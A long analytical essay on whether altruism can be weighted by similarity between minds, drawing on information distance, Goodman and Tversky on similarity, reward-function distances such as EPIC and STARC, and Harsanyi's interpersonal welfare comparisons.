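Ines and Karl seem to follow different algorithms, but it is hard to say in general when two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule for deciding whether two programs express the same algorithm captures the ordinary idea of sameness, partly because reasonable people disagree about particular cases. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the matter "a subjective decision".

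*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Blass and colleagues, describes two obvious rules that both fail. Counting programs as the same if they always give the same output for the same input is too coarse, because a clever method for finding the cheapest network of roads between towns would then be the same algorithm as trying every possible network. This rule is also impossible to apply in general, since no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Requiring identical code is too strict, because adding a comment would create a new algorithm.

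A chain of small edits can connect two programs that have nothing in common, so such a chain doesn't show that they are the same. A programmer could add a second method to a long program as a few lines of unused code, switch over to it, and then delete the old method piece by piece, without any single edit changing much. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) uses a family of rules that each capture sameness only to some degree, and the 2025 paper measures distances between programs instead of sorting them. Similarity weighting doesn't require a test for whether two minds are the same, because it uses degrees of likeness.

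Bennett, Gács, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define a distance between any two objects that we can describe in bits. Let K(a | b) be the length of the shortest program that produces description a when given description b. The information distance is the length of the shortest program that can turn either description into the other, and up to a small correction it equals

E(a, b) = max{ K(a | b), K(b | a) }

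Suppose that two minds each have a description of 1,000 random-looking bits, sharing the first 900 and differing in some of the last 100. A program needs only 100 bits to convert either description into the other, rather than 100 for each direction. It records which of the last 100 bits differ, and flipping those bits works both ways. Dividing this distance of 100 bits by the length of the longer description gives 0.1, so one could call these minds 90 percent alike.

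We need to measure conversion in both directions because one direction can be misleadingly easy. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) points out that a very short program can turn any text into an empty one by deleting it, even though a long random text isn't close to an empty one. If we measured only the length of the program needed to turn our own mind into another, a nearly empty mind would count as almost identical to ours.

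Bennett and colleagues call information distance universal, meaning roughly that it places two objects close together whenever any acceptable computable measure does. Nobody has to choose in advance which similarities matter, but every systematic relation between minds then brings them closer. As with Hendrycks's mutual information, the political rival who always takes the opposite side counts as very close to the agent, because a short program can reverse every opinion.

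The measure also ignores how long a program takes to run, as *The similarity metric* stresses. Text encrypted with a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to break is still close to the original, because a short program could recover the original by trying every possibility, even if that took longer than the age of the universe.

Program length also depends on the programming language. *Exact Expression For Information Distance* (2014) defines it relative to a chosen reference machine. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, because an interpreter can run programs from one language in the other. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the choice of language can reverse the result of comparing the two 1,000-bit minds. For minds with a trillion bits, 500 bits make no practical difference, so this dependence could be acceptable in a moral weight if the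 choice is between ordinary languages.

The measure does not work with every description language. A contrived language might include a short name for the complete mind of each member of the agent's family. The family members' minds would then differ by only a few bits, but they would have almost nothing in common as a share of their new, very short descriptions. Anyone using the measure therefore has to choose a simple language with no particular people built into it.

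### Respects and grain

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a claim of similarity has no content until we choose the respects in which to compare things. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he considers the proposal that two things are more alike the more properties they share. Suppose that every class of things defines a property, and that the world contains only an agent, a friend and a stranger. The agent and the friend share two properties, because they both belong to the class containing just the two of them and to the class containing all three. The agent and the stranger also share two properties, for the same reason. In a world of n things, any two share 2^(n−2) properties, so this count makes every pair equally similar.

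Quine (1969) saw that denying that most of these classes are real properties only moves the problem to what counts as a property. Goodman thought it was more to the point to count important properties, but that importance changes with people's interests. In one of his examples, a pilot at an airport compares suitcases by weight, while a passenger compares them by owner and destination. In another, one glass contains water, a second contains hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third contains water with red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because the acid is dangerous to drink.

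Similarity weighting is still possible if its defenders choose the respects in which minds are compared and keep them fixed. Parfit, for example, gives a list that includes memory, intention, belief and character. If an agent chose the respects after seeing whom they would favour, its weights would be arbitrary, however precise its measurements. Goodman also argues that once someone names a shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing. "I care about her because her mind is like mine" becomes "I care about her because she shares my values", and the speaker then has to defend the importance of shared values.

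Even when we compare two minds in the same respect, the comparison can be coarse or fine. Goodman asks whether someone who hears "Do that again" after swatting a fly should swat another fly or repeat the same arm movement. Two Othello players who both give up a piece now to take a corner later agree on a coarse comparison of their plans, even if they differ on a finer one because they move to different squares. No two minds match at all if the comparison is fine enough, and everyone who avoids pain and seeks food has the same mind if it is coarse enough.

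### How people judge likeness

One could let people's own judgements determine the respects and the grain. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such judgements and found patterns that no measure of distance can reproduce. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each object as a set of features and takes its similarity to another object to increase with the features they share and decrease with those that only one of them has. One form of his model gives a number between 0 and 1:

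f(A∩B) / [ f(A∩B) + α f(A−B) + β f(B−A) ]

Here A∩B stands for the shared features, A−B for those only the first object has, and B−A for those only the second has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and α and β determine how much the unshared features count.

When α and β differ, similarity can be asymmetric, and Tversky found that people's judgements often are. He gave 69 Israeli students pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred in a comparison. All but 3 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. He also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs, reversing the order of the countries for one group. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. In Tversky's account, people focus on the first object in a comparison, so its distinctive features reduce the similarity more than the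 second's do.

Moral weights can be asymmetric, since the weighted sum doesn't require s_ij to equal s_ji. Suppose an agent has 10 equally prominent features, a friend has 30, and they share 6. With α = 1 and β = 0, the agent's weight on the friend is 6/10 and the friend's weight on the agent is 6/30. Oddly, this means a simple mind should care much more about a rich one than the rich one should care about it. If both parameters are 1, each weight is about 0.18, and if both are 1/2, each is 0.3. Because the weights for the same two minds can range from about 0.18 to 0.6, anyone using this measure has to justify the parameters.

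People may also judge one thing similar to a second, and the second similar to a third, without judging the first similar to the third. Distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Information distance satisfies it up to a small correction, because we can run one conversion program after another. Tversky doubted that judgements of similarity always do. In his example, Jamaica resembled Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. This isn't a problem for a moral weight, because we can care about a friend without caring much about that friend's friends.

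His findings on context are more damaging. When students were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. If moral weights followed such judgements, the presence of a third person could reverse which of two people an agent should help, even though neither of them had changed. The wording of the question also matters. Most students who were asked which pair of countries was more similar chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but so did most students in another group who were asked which pair was more different.

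These are facts about how people judge similarity. A theorist could avoid the shifts by fixing the features and parameters permanently, but then people's judgements would no longer determine what those should be.

### From a measure to a weight

Ordinary measurement error is not a serious problem, provided that the errors don't consistently favour some beings over others. Each being's welfare is multiplied by its weight, so an agent that thinks a weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 can use 0.5 and get the same expected total.

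The choice of grain can't be averaged away so easily, because there may be no hidden fact about which grain is right. Suppose someone matches the Othello player exactly as well as his younger self did, and the player can give up 10 units of welfare to bring this person 20. The same 144 positions give two possible weights for the other person's welfare. If the player uses the share of identical moves, 57 percent, the gain counts for 11.4 and he should help. If he uses the peculiarity of 0.41, the gain counts for 8.2 and he should refuse.

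Even if we agreed on who is more similar to whom, the weights would still be undetermined. Tversky's similarity scale, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero, so a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the similarity of a score of 10. The weighted sum depends on such ratios. We can set the agent's own weight at 1 and the weight of a mind that shares nothing with the agent at 0, but this doesn't determine the values in between.

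Suppose a friend has a similarity of 0.9 and a stranger 0.3, and the agent can give either 10 units to the friend or 40 to the stranger. If the weights equal the similarities, the friend's gain counts for 9 and the stranger's for 12. If the weights are the squares of the similarities, the friend's gain counts for 8.1 and the stranger's for 3.6. The two rules therefore favor different choices, even though both rank people in the same order by weight.

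Hendrycks removes this freedom by counting bits and giving every bit the same weight. But equal amounts of information can differ greatly in importance. Under his rule, a bit that records whether a woman would betray her friends counts as much as one that records whether she prefers tea to coffee.

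## Comparing two utility functions

A utility function records how much each thing matters to an agent, so a comparison of two utility functions can count loyalty to friends for more than a taste for tea. The comparison covers only what the agents want, not how they think, remember or feel.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are planning an evening together. They can stay in (A), see a film (B) or go to a concert (C). Ruth's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and Omar's are 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other does not give a meaningful distance between their preferences.

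### Why subtraction fails

Utilities represent choices between gambles. Ruth's utility for the film lies halfway between the other two because she is indifferent between seeing the film for certain and a coin toss between staying in and the concert. The numbers 100, 110 and 120 would represent her preferences equally well. In general, U and aU + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b. If we subtract Omar's utilities from Ruth's, we get 0, −1 and 1 with her original numbers and 100, 108 and 119 with the new ones, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

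*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes how badly the numerical difference between two utility functions can mislead us about how much their preferences differ. Multiplying a function by a large enough positive constant moves it as far as we like from the original without changing the preferences it represents. If we instead multiply it by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number, we get two functions that are almost identical but represent opposite preferences.

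The same problem arises within one person. Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right can't weight each theory's values by its probability and add them up, because the theories have no common unit. Nobody is bargaining or lying here, so the difficulty doesn't come from conflict between people. The weighted sum Σ_j s_ij x_j avoids this problem only by assuming that welfare already has a common scale, and it leaves open how much welfare a given preference represents.

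### Putting utilities on one scale

One common repair is to stretch or shrink every function so that the agent's worst outcome has a value of 0 and its best a value of 1:

(U − min U) / (max U − min U)

Ruth's utilities become 0, 0.5 and 1, and Omar's 0, 1 and 0.5. If they add these up to choose an evening, the film and the concert tie at 1.5. This method assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, and its result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add a trip to Venice, which neither can afford, with an original utility of 20 for Ruth and 2 for Omar. Ruth's values for the film and the concert fall to 0.05 and 0.1, while Omar's stay the same. Adding the trip therefore breaks the tie, and the film wins by 1.05 to 0.6.

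It also rewards exaggeration. Without Venice on the list, Ruth could claim that the film is as bad as staying in, and report 0, 0 and 1. The concert would then win by 1.5 to 1.

Another repair is to divide each function by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the agent's utilities spread around their average. This assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, as measured by that spread, and it requires a probability for each outcome. If the three evenings are equally likely, Ruth's honest report puts a gap of 1.22 between staying in and the film, and the same gap between the film and the concert. Her exaggerated report changes these gaps to 0 and 2.12. She gains influence over the choice between the film and the concert but loses all influence over the choice between the film and staying in. If they both already knew that they would go out, staying in would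 have a probability of 0, and the exaggeration would make no difference. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued for this method, which gives people no incentive to misreport as long as they agree on how likely each outcome is.

To calculate the correlation between two utility functions, we subtract each agent's average utility, divide by its standard deviation, multiply the two agents' results for each outcome, and average the products. Shifting either function or rescaling it by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. It is undefined if either agent doesn't care which outcome occurs. Like the standard deviation, it depends on the outcomes' probabilities.

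### How the expected outcomes change the result

If B and C each have probability p, the correlation between Ruth's and Omar's utilities is

ρ = (4 − 9p) / (5 − 9p)

| Probability of staying in | Of the film | Of the concert | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.7 |

Ruth and Omar agree that staying in is the worst option but disagree about the others. Their agreement dominates the comparison as long as staying in is a real possibility. Once it is nearly ruled out, the comparison depends almost entirely on their disagreement, so two friends with a minor difference in taste appear to have opposing preferences.

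If Ruth used the correlation as her weight on Omar's welfare, she would have a reason to hurt him in the last row's case. She would give up 6 units of her own welfare to reduce his by 10, because she would count his loss as a gain of 7. She could replace negative weights with 0, but Omar's weight would still vary between 0 and almost 0.8 depending on how likely they were to go out.

Treating all outcomes as equally likely would test whether preferences agree in general, not only where the agents will probably end up, but it would make the result depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count staying in with a book, with a board game and with the radio as separate outcomes, and both friends give all three a utility of 0, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.69, even though no preference has changed. As with comparisons of whole minds, someone has to choose how finely to divide what is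 being compared.

### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers have studied this problem because they train systems on goals they can't specify exactly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers often have to learn the reward function from people's choices, and then want to know how far the learned function is from what people want.

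Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why watching the system isn't enough to tell whether it has learned people's preferences. If people prefer A to B to C and the system has learned to prefer A to C to B, it will go to A, as people want. But if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, which people like least.

They proposed a distance called EPIC, which gives a value of 0 to some reward functions that look different but always lead to the same best policies. A designer may give a robot extra points for approaching a door and take them away when it retreats, for example. If Φ(s) measures how promising a state is and γ is the discount on later rewards, this adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step. The additions cancel along the way, so the best route stays the same. EPIC removes them by converting each function to

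R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the converted functions and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent preferences and 1 for opposite ones. Ruth and Omar's three correlations would give distances of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.92.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is how much an agent loses, by its own reward function, if it follows the policy that is best under the other agent's. The limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, it rules nothing out once the distance reaches 1/8, because it is then at least as large as the greatest possible loss.

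EPIC also depends on which steps the researchers sample. They tested this in a maze with a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one except near a spot behind a wall, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. Its EPIC distance from the true function was 0.017 when they sampled the movements of a random agent, 0.00005 when they sampled an expert's, and 0.397 when they mixed the two. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly at the real task, with an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true rewards. A rarely visited part of the maze made the difference, much as a small chance of staying in changed the result for Ruth and Omar.

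EPIC's averages can include impossible steps, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may give meaningless values for such steps, since its training never covered them. The paper proposes DARD, which relies on steps closer to those the environment allows.

Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances, called STARC, that takes the environment fully into account. These distances ignore the extra points for approaching a goal, and they also ignore how a reward is spread over the chance results of an action. For example, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin flip is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way. STARC removes both kinds of difference, rescales the functions to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions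 rank all policies in the same order, while EPIC can give a positive distance to two functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

STARC distances also give upper and lower bounds on regret. Suppose one agent replaces any policy with another that it likes at least as much. The most the other agent can lose, as a share of the difference between its best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. For Ruth and Omar, the worst case is replacing the concert with a coin toss between staying in and the film. Omar likes the coin toss as much as the concert, but Ruth values the concert at 2 and the coin toss at 0.5, so she loses 1.5, or 75 percent of her range.

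Skalse and colleagues proved that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and they call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. The result is strong for judging whether a distance is close to 0, but a similarity weight requires more, because constant factors can change who counts as closer. Suppose a third friend, Lena, has utilities of 1, 0 and 2 for the same three evenings. Some ways of comparing utilities make Lena and Omar equally close to Ruth, while others make one of them closer.

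| Comparison with Ruth | Omar | Lena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, outcomes equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine of the angle between the utilities, with A set to 0 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Pairs of outcomes ranked as Ruth ranks them | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ruth's loss if the friend picks the evening | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth's greatest loss from a change the friend would accept | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the average and setting A to 0 are both valid ways to remove the arbitrary shift, but only setting A to 0 makes Omar much closer than Lena. The loss from letting a friend pick the evening corresponds to the weakest measure in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which tests only whether the other agent's favourite option is also good by one's own standards. Lena passes because she also likes the concert best. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*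 (2026) uses a score called TAC, which compares how two reward functions rank whole courses of action, including those that neither ranks highest.

STARC distances correlated more closely with regret than the older EPIC and DARD distances when Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. It also depended on how size was measured, and one unusual choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's conversion to 0.052.

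In a larger test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances ranked the reward functions correctly but were the wrong size. On a scale where opposite functions should be 2 apart, a function equivalent to the true one came out at 0.90 instead of 0. The researchers thought this was harmless for ranking reward functions, but it would matter for a moral weight. If an agent set the weight to 1 minus half the distance, it would give someone with exactly its own preferences a weight of 0.55 instead of 1.

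Middling distances are also easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are about the same distance apart. It gives that distance as close to 0.5, though by its formula two unrelated functions are about 0.71 apart. We should therefore expect a distance in this region between agents whose preferences are unrelated.

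Later work has mostly dealt with how much computation and data these methods need. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but fewer than 400 are possible for an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most steps are missing from the sample, and STARC takes a lot of computation in large environments. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adjusts for the missing steps. In its experiments, reward functions inferred from the same agent's behaviour came out more alike under SRRD than under the earlier methods, and those from different agents came out less alike. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses EPIC, taking half its observations from a random policy and half from a trained one to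 avoid a skewed sample.

Such distances are most useful when researchers have data that include the true rewards, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but nobody has such data for a person.

Knowing the exact distance between two agents' goals isn't enough to predict how the agents will act. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied training in which a language model gradually becomes more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. They proved, for a simplified version of this training, that two reward functions lead to nearly the same behaviour if they differ only on answers that the model was very unlikely to give at the start. They also proved that some errors in a reward function help, because a model can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already gives often, and undervaluing those answers can move it on to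 better ones. So an agent whose goals differ slightly from yours may serve your goals better than an agent that shares them exactly.

### Like minds and like preferences

Two egoists can have the same character and want opposite things. Suppose Vera and her twin Nora both care only about themselves, love cake equally, and find one slice in the fridge. Vera's utility is 1 if she eats it and 0 if Nora does, and Nora's is the reverse. Over these two outcomes, the correlation between their utilities is −1.

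We could also describe the outcomes from each sister's point of view, as "I eat the cake" and "my sister eats the cake". Both sisters then assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1. This description shows how alike their characters are, while the earlier one shows how far they would agree on what should happen. Vera has good reason to expect Nora to think as she does, but no reason to expect Nora to take her side. Someone who weights others by resemblance has to decide which kind of resemblance matters.

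Very different minds can also want the same outcome. A devout nurse and an atheist mathematician may share few memories, beliefs or habits of thought, yet both rank every outcome by how many people it would protect from malaria. A STARC distance between their goals would be 0. Conversely, measures of shared information put the political rival who always takes the opposite side close to the agent, even though a distance between their political preferences would be as large as possible.

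Two people can share a goal without caring about each other. The nurse has reason to help the mathematician's work because it will save lives, even if she gives his happiness no weight. If each of them cared only about malaria and then began to care about the other's comfort too, their preferences would become less alike.

There is a further problem if the weight on someone's welfare depends on how similar their utility function is. Utility functions already include concern for others, so the weights partly determine themselves. Suppose that two agents give each other's welfare a weight of s, and that their welfare varies independently and by the same amount. The correlation between x_1 + s x_2 and x_2 + s x_1 is

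ρ = 2s / (1 + s²)

If the weight s starts at 0.1, the correlation is about 0.20. If the agents then adopt 0.20 as their weight, the correlation rises to 0.38, and repeating this gives 0.67, 0.92 and eventually 1. Starting from slight ill will, at −0.1, the same process leads to −1. The weight stays unchanged only at 0 (complete indifference), 1 (complete devotion) and −1 (complete hatred), and even slight sympathy or dislike grows until it reaches the corresponding extreme. A defender of similarity weighting can avoid this by comparing only self-regarding tastes or by measuring the similarity of minds in some other way.

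### Caring about another's whole utility

A different loop arises when agents care about how well each other's preferences are satisfied. A mother may want her son to get what he wants, and what he wants may include her happiness. If two agents each give a weight of a to the other's whole utility, then

U_1 = x_1 + aU_2 and U_2 = x_2 + aU_1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_1 = x_1 + ax_2 + a²U_1, and so

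U_1 = (x_1 + ax_2) / (1 − a²)

as long as a is below 1. If a is 1/2, then U_1 = (4/3)x_1 + (2/3)x_2. The other agent's welfare still counts half as much as one's own, so with only two agents the loop changes the size of the numbers and none of the choices.

The formula breaks down when a reaches 1. If two lovers care only about satisfying each other's preferences, we can conclude only that U_1 equals U_2, and any shared value satisfies this equation. If a is 2, the formula gives −(x_1 + 2x_2)/3, which would mean that two people who care intensely about each other want each other to suffer.

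With more agents, the loop does change choices. If three people each give a weight of 1/4 to the others' utilities, each ends up valuing another's welfare at 1/3 of their own, because each also cares about the other indirectly, through the third person. A unique and sensible solution exists if the weights each person gives to others add up to less than 1. Raw overlap fails this test because its weights on billions of strangers add up to far more than 1. Similarity weighting avoids the problem if s multiplies welfare, x, as in Kaarel and Hendrycks's sum.

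The loop also affects how altruists fare when a group adds up its members' utilities. Suppose that each of five siblings gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the others' utilities, except for the eldest, who gives 0.2. If we solve the equations and add up all five utilities, each younger sibling's welfare counts for 1.94 and the eldest's for only 1.77, so the most generous sibling gets the least consideration. If the eldest had also given the others a weight of 0.1, everyone's welfare would have counted equally.

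One proposed remedy is for each sibling to care only about the others' own welfare, not about whom they care about. The younger siblings then give the eldest the same weight as they give one another. But the eldest is still at a disadvantage in the joint sum, where his welfare counts for 1.4 and each of the others' for 1.5. If we also give everyone an equal say by rescaling the utility functions so that the weights in each add up to 1, the figures become 0.84 and 1.04. This is because the eldest gives a larger share of his total weight to other people, which leaves a smaller share for his own welfare.

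Some people accept this result. The eldest gets part of what he wants whenever his siblings do well, so a group that aims to satisfy preferences can please him by helping them. On this view, the worry that people will hide or suppress their generosity is a reason to choose the group's rules carefully, but not evidence about what is good. This reply works if the aim is to satisfy preferences, but much less well if the aim is welfare, because the eldest's toothache hurts as much as anyone else's. Kaarel's social planner adds up welfare directly, so it counts all five siblings equally however generous they are.

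Similarity weights create another inequality in a joint sum, because each person's welfare counts in proportion to the total weight that everyone, including that person, gives it. For example, two people with similar minds might weight each other's welfare at 0.8, while each of them and an eccentric neighbour weight each other's at 0.1. If all three weight their own welfare at 1, the sum counts the similar pair's welfare at 1.9 each and the neighbour's at 1.2.

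## Judging another's welfare by one's own

An agent that knows exactly how similar someone is to itself still needs to know x_j, the welfare that person stands to gain or lose. Rescaling utility functions to a common range only assumes an answer. People often estimate x_j by imagining themselves in the other person's place. For example, a man who would hate to lose his job assumes his neighbour would hate to lose hers.

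Judging another person's welfare by one's own works better the more alike the two people are. An agent that weights others by similarity may therefore use similarity both to decide how much someone's welfare counts and to guess how much welfare is at stake.

### Harsanyi's method

The economist John Harsanyi turned imagining oneself in another's place into a method for interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one being gains or loses more welfare than another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) describes the method. An observer imagines being each of several people, with that person's income, health and social position, and also their tastes, education and values. She then ranks the lives by which she would rather lead. Economists call this ranking her extended preferences because it covers whose life she leads as well as what happens in it.

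The observer has to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she dislikes fish but the other person loves it, she should imagine enjoying it. Harsanyi held that a person's interests depend on that person's own preferences, whatever anyone else thinks is good for them.

We can turn the observer's ranking into numbers by having her choose between gambles, as we did with Ruth's evenings. Suppose she would rather be a particular nurse than a particular fisherman, and the fisherman than a particular prisoner. We can give the nurse's life a value of 1 and the prisoner's a value of 0. If she is indifferent between having the fisherman's life for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the nurse's life and a 1/4 chance of the prisoner's, the fisherman's life gets a value of 0.75. Raising the prisoner's welfare to the fisherman's level would then be three times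 as large a gain as raising the fisherman's to the nurse's.

Comparing welfare through extended preferences works only if every observer has the same ones, since otherwise the comparison depends on who makes it. Harsanyi assumed that people share a basic psychology, so that once an observer has allowed for differences in taste and upbringing, she will react as the other person does. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, notes that Harsanyi defended this "similarity postulate" on practical grounds, as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available. Adler sees no particular reason to expect such agreement. One observer might prefer a short, brilliant life to a long, quiet one, and another the reverse. Harsanyi could treat this as one more difference in taste for them to set aside, but an observer who sets aside all her tastes has no basis for choosing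 between the two lives.

The method also assumes that gaps between the numbers measure gaps in welfare, though choices between gambles also depend on people's attitudes to risk. The observer may dislike risk so much that she values each life at the square root of its welfare. The fisherman's welfare would then be about 0.56, whose square root is about 0.75. She would accept the same gamble, but the prisoner's gain would be only about 1.3 times the fisherman's.

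Harsanyi used extended preferences to defend utilitarianism. He argued that an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever maximized average welfare. Someone who weights others by similarity can reject the equal chances but still use extended preferences to estimate another agent's welfare, x_j, and then multiply it by the similarity weight, s_ij.

### Imagining life as someone else

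Adler objects that nobody can fully imagine being another person, because some facts about a person are essential to who they are. In his example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, compares a life that Cleopatra might have led, ending in a Roman prison, with one that Shakespeare might have led. Under Harsanyi's method, she asks whether she would rather rule Egypt in the first century BC or write *Hamlet*. But if Sue couldn't have been born centuries earlier, she is comparing two impossible situations. Even if a birth date isn't essential to a person, Adler thinks some characteristics surely are.

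Sue could leave out the impossible parts of being Cleopatra and imagine only the rest, such as the wealth and imprisonment. This won't work if Sue's history of perceptions and memories is essential to who she is, because she would have to leave out most of what went on in Cleopatra's mind. She could instead make believe that she is Cleopatra, as an actor does. Adler replies that our preferences about fiction are a poor guide to welfare. A story about an addict who dies just after resolving to quit might grip Sue more than one about a contented accountant, but she would still rather be the accountant.

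She could instead compare only how the two lives feel to the people living them. Adler objects with the example of "Fakespeare", who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but whose plays are junk. If real achievement is part of welfare, Shakespeare is better off.

The objection is especially awkward for people who think that psychology makes someone who they are. In Hendrycks's view, an agent that took on all of Cleopatra's memories and values would lose almost its entire identity pattern. The agent might therefore dislike the thought of living as Cleopatra even if her life was good. Her lack of resemblance to the agent would then count against her twice, first by lowering its estimate of x_j and again by lowering her importance through s_ij.

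Adler also points out that someone can prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to welfare. If two people commit the same crime and only one goes to prison, a spectator who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment may prefer to be the prisoner, even though the prisoner is worse off. Gandjour replies that Harsanyi wanted his observers to make moral judgements. That reply may work for ranking whole societies, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know how much prison harms the prisoner.

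Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy. Empathy is taking up someone else's perspective, and sympathy is caring about them for their own sake. The philosopher Stephen Darwall observes that someone can empathise without sympathising, since a sadist may empathise with a victim very well. If Sue cares only about Cleopatra, she can prefer that Cleopatra die from a snakebite rather than spend her life in prison. She doesn't have to imagine becoming Cleopatra, and Sue's own taste in stories doesn't affect her preference.

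Comparisons between two people need a different procedure, because Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler instead asks the spectator to judge directly which of them is better off. If all suitably informed spectators agree, he counts that as substantial evidence. But the spectators may well still start from how they would feel themselves.

Gandjour mainly objects that Adler's account, like Harsanyi's, doesn't measure how much better off one person is than another. Similarity weighting requires those amounts. Suppose an agent gives Maurice a weight of 0.3 and Jean a weight of 0.6. If it knows only that Maurice would gain more from its help, it can't decide whom to help. If Maurice would gain 10 units and Jean 8, their weighted gains are 3 and 4.8, so the agent should help Jean. If Jean would instead gain only 3, her weighted gain is 1.8, so it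 should help Maurice.

### Projection in interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought some projection is unavoidable. In Gandjour's summary, whenever we interpret what other people do, we compare their mental states with our own and project some aspects of our own minds onto them. When a man opens an umbrella, we assume he believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, as we would. Without assuming any shared beliefs or desires, we couldn't tell what he was doing. On Davidson's view, our ability to understand people therefore already includes the basis for comparing them.

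This argument is more convincing about what people want than about how much they want it. Gandjour cites the philosopher Ruth Weintraub's objection that interpretation only requires us to assign everyone a scale with the same top and bottom. We would then treat a calm person's dearest wish as being as strong as a passionate person's, without knowing whether it is.

The philosopher Mauro Rossi tried to repair Davidson's argument with a "principle of similarity". He argued that we can interpret other people only if we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified and covers the strength of preferences, we can compare how strong people's preferences are by imagining ourselves in their situation.

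But a belief we need to interpret someone may still be false. A chess player interpreting her father's moves may have to assume that he is trying to win, although he is secretly letting her win. Gandjour adds that people's circumstances usually differ, and that when they do, Rossi's approach reveals only how strong each person's preferences are relative to that person's other preferences. We might learn that a pianist wants a concert twice as much as a holiday, and that a farmer wants rain twice as much as a new tractor, without learning whether the pianist wants the concert more than the farmer wants rain.

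### One species, many cultures

If evolution has given all humans similar minds, judging others' welfare by our own should usually work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that natural selection has made us "hyper-similar". Schulz's *Intraspecific economics* (2025) reconstructs the argument by comparing minds with livers. Human livers work in much the same way, partly because selection favours livers that work well and partly because humans are closely related, with a genetic diversity of about 0.1 percent. Our evaluations guide choices that affect whether we survive and have children, so we might expect evolution to have made our evaluations similar too.

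Schulz doesn't find this convincing as it stands. Even normal variation within a species can be large. Sugar maple leaves are generally between 3 and 6 inches across, so one can be twice as wide as another. A twofold difference in how strongly two people feel would often change whom an agent should help. Selection can also favour more than one solution to a problem. People in the Tibetan highlands, for example, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other populations.

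His main objection is that people learn much of what they value from their culture, and may also learn how intensely to value it. Some children grow up with Stoic or Buddhist teachings about restraint, while others hear the biblical story of Jacob, who tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted. If these lessons affect how strongly people feel, belonging to the same species doesn't guarantee that their feelings are on the same scale.

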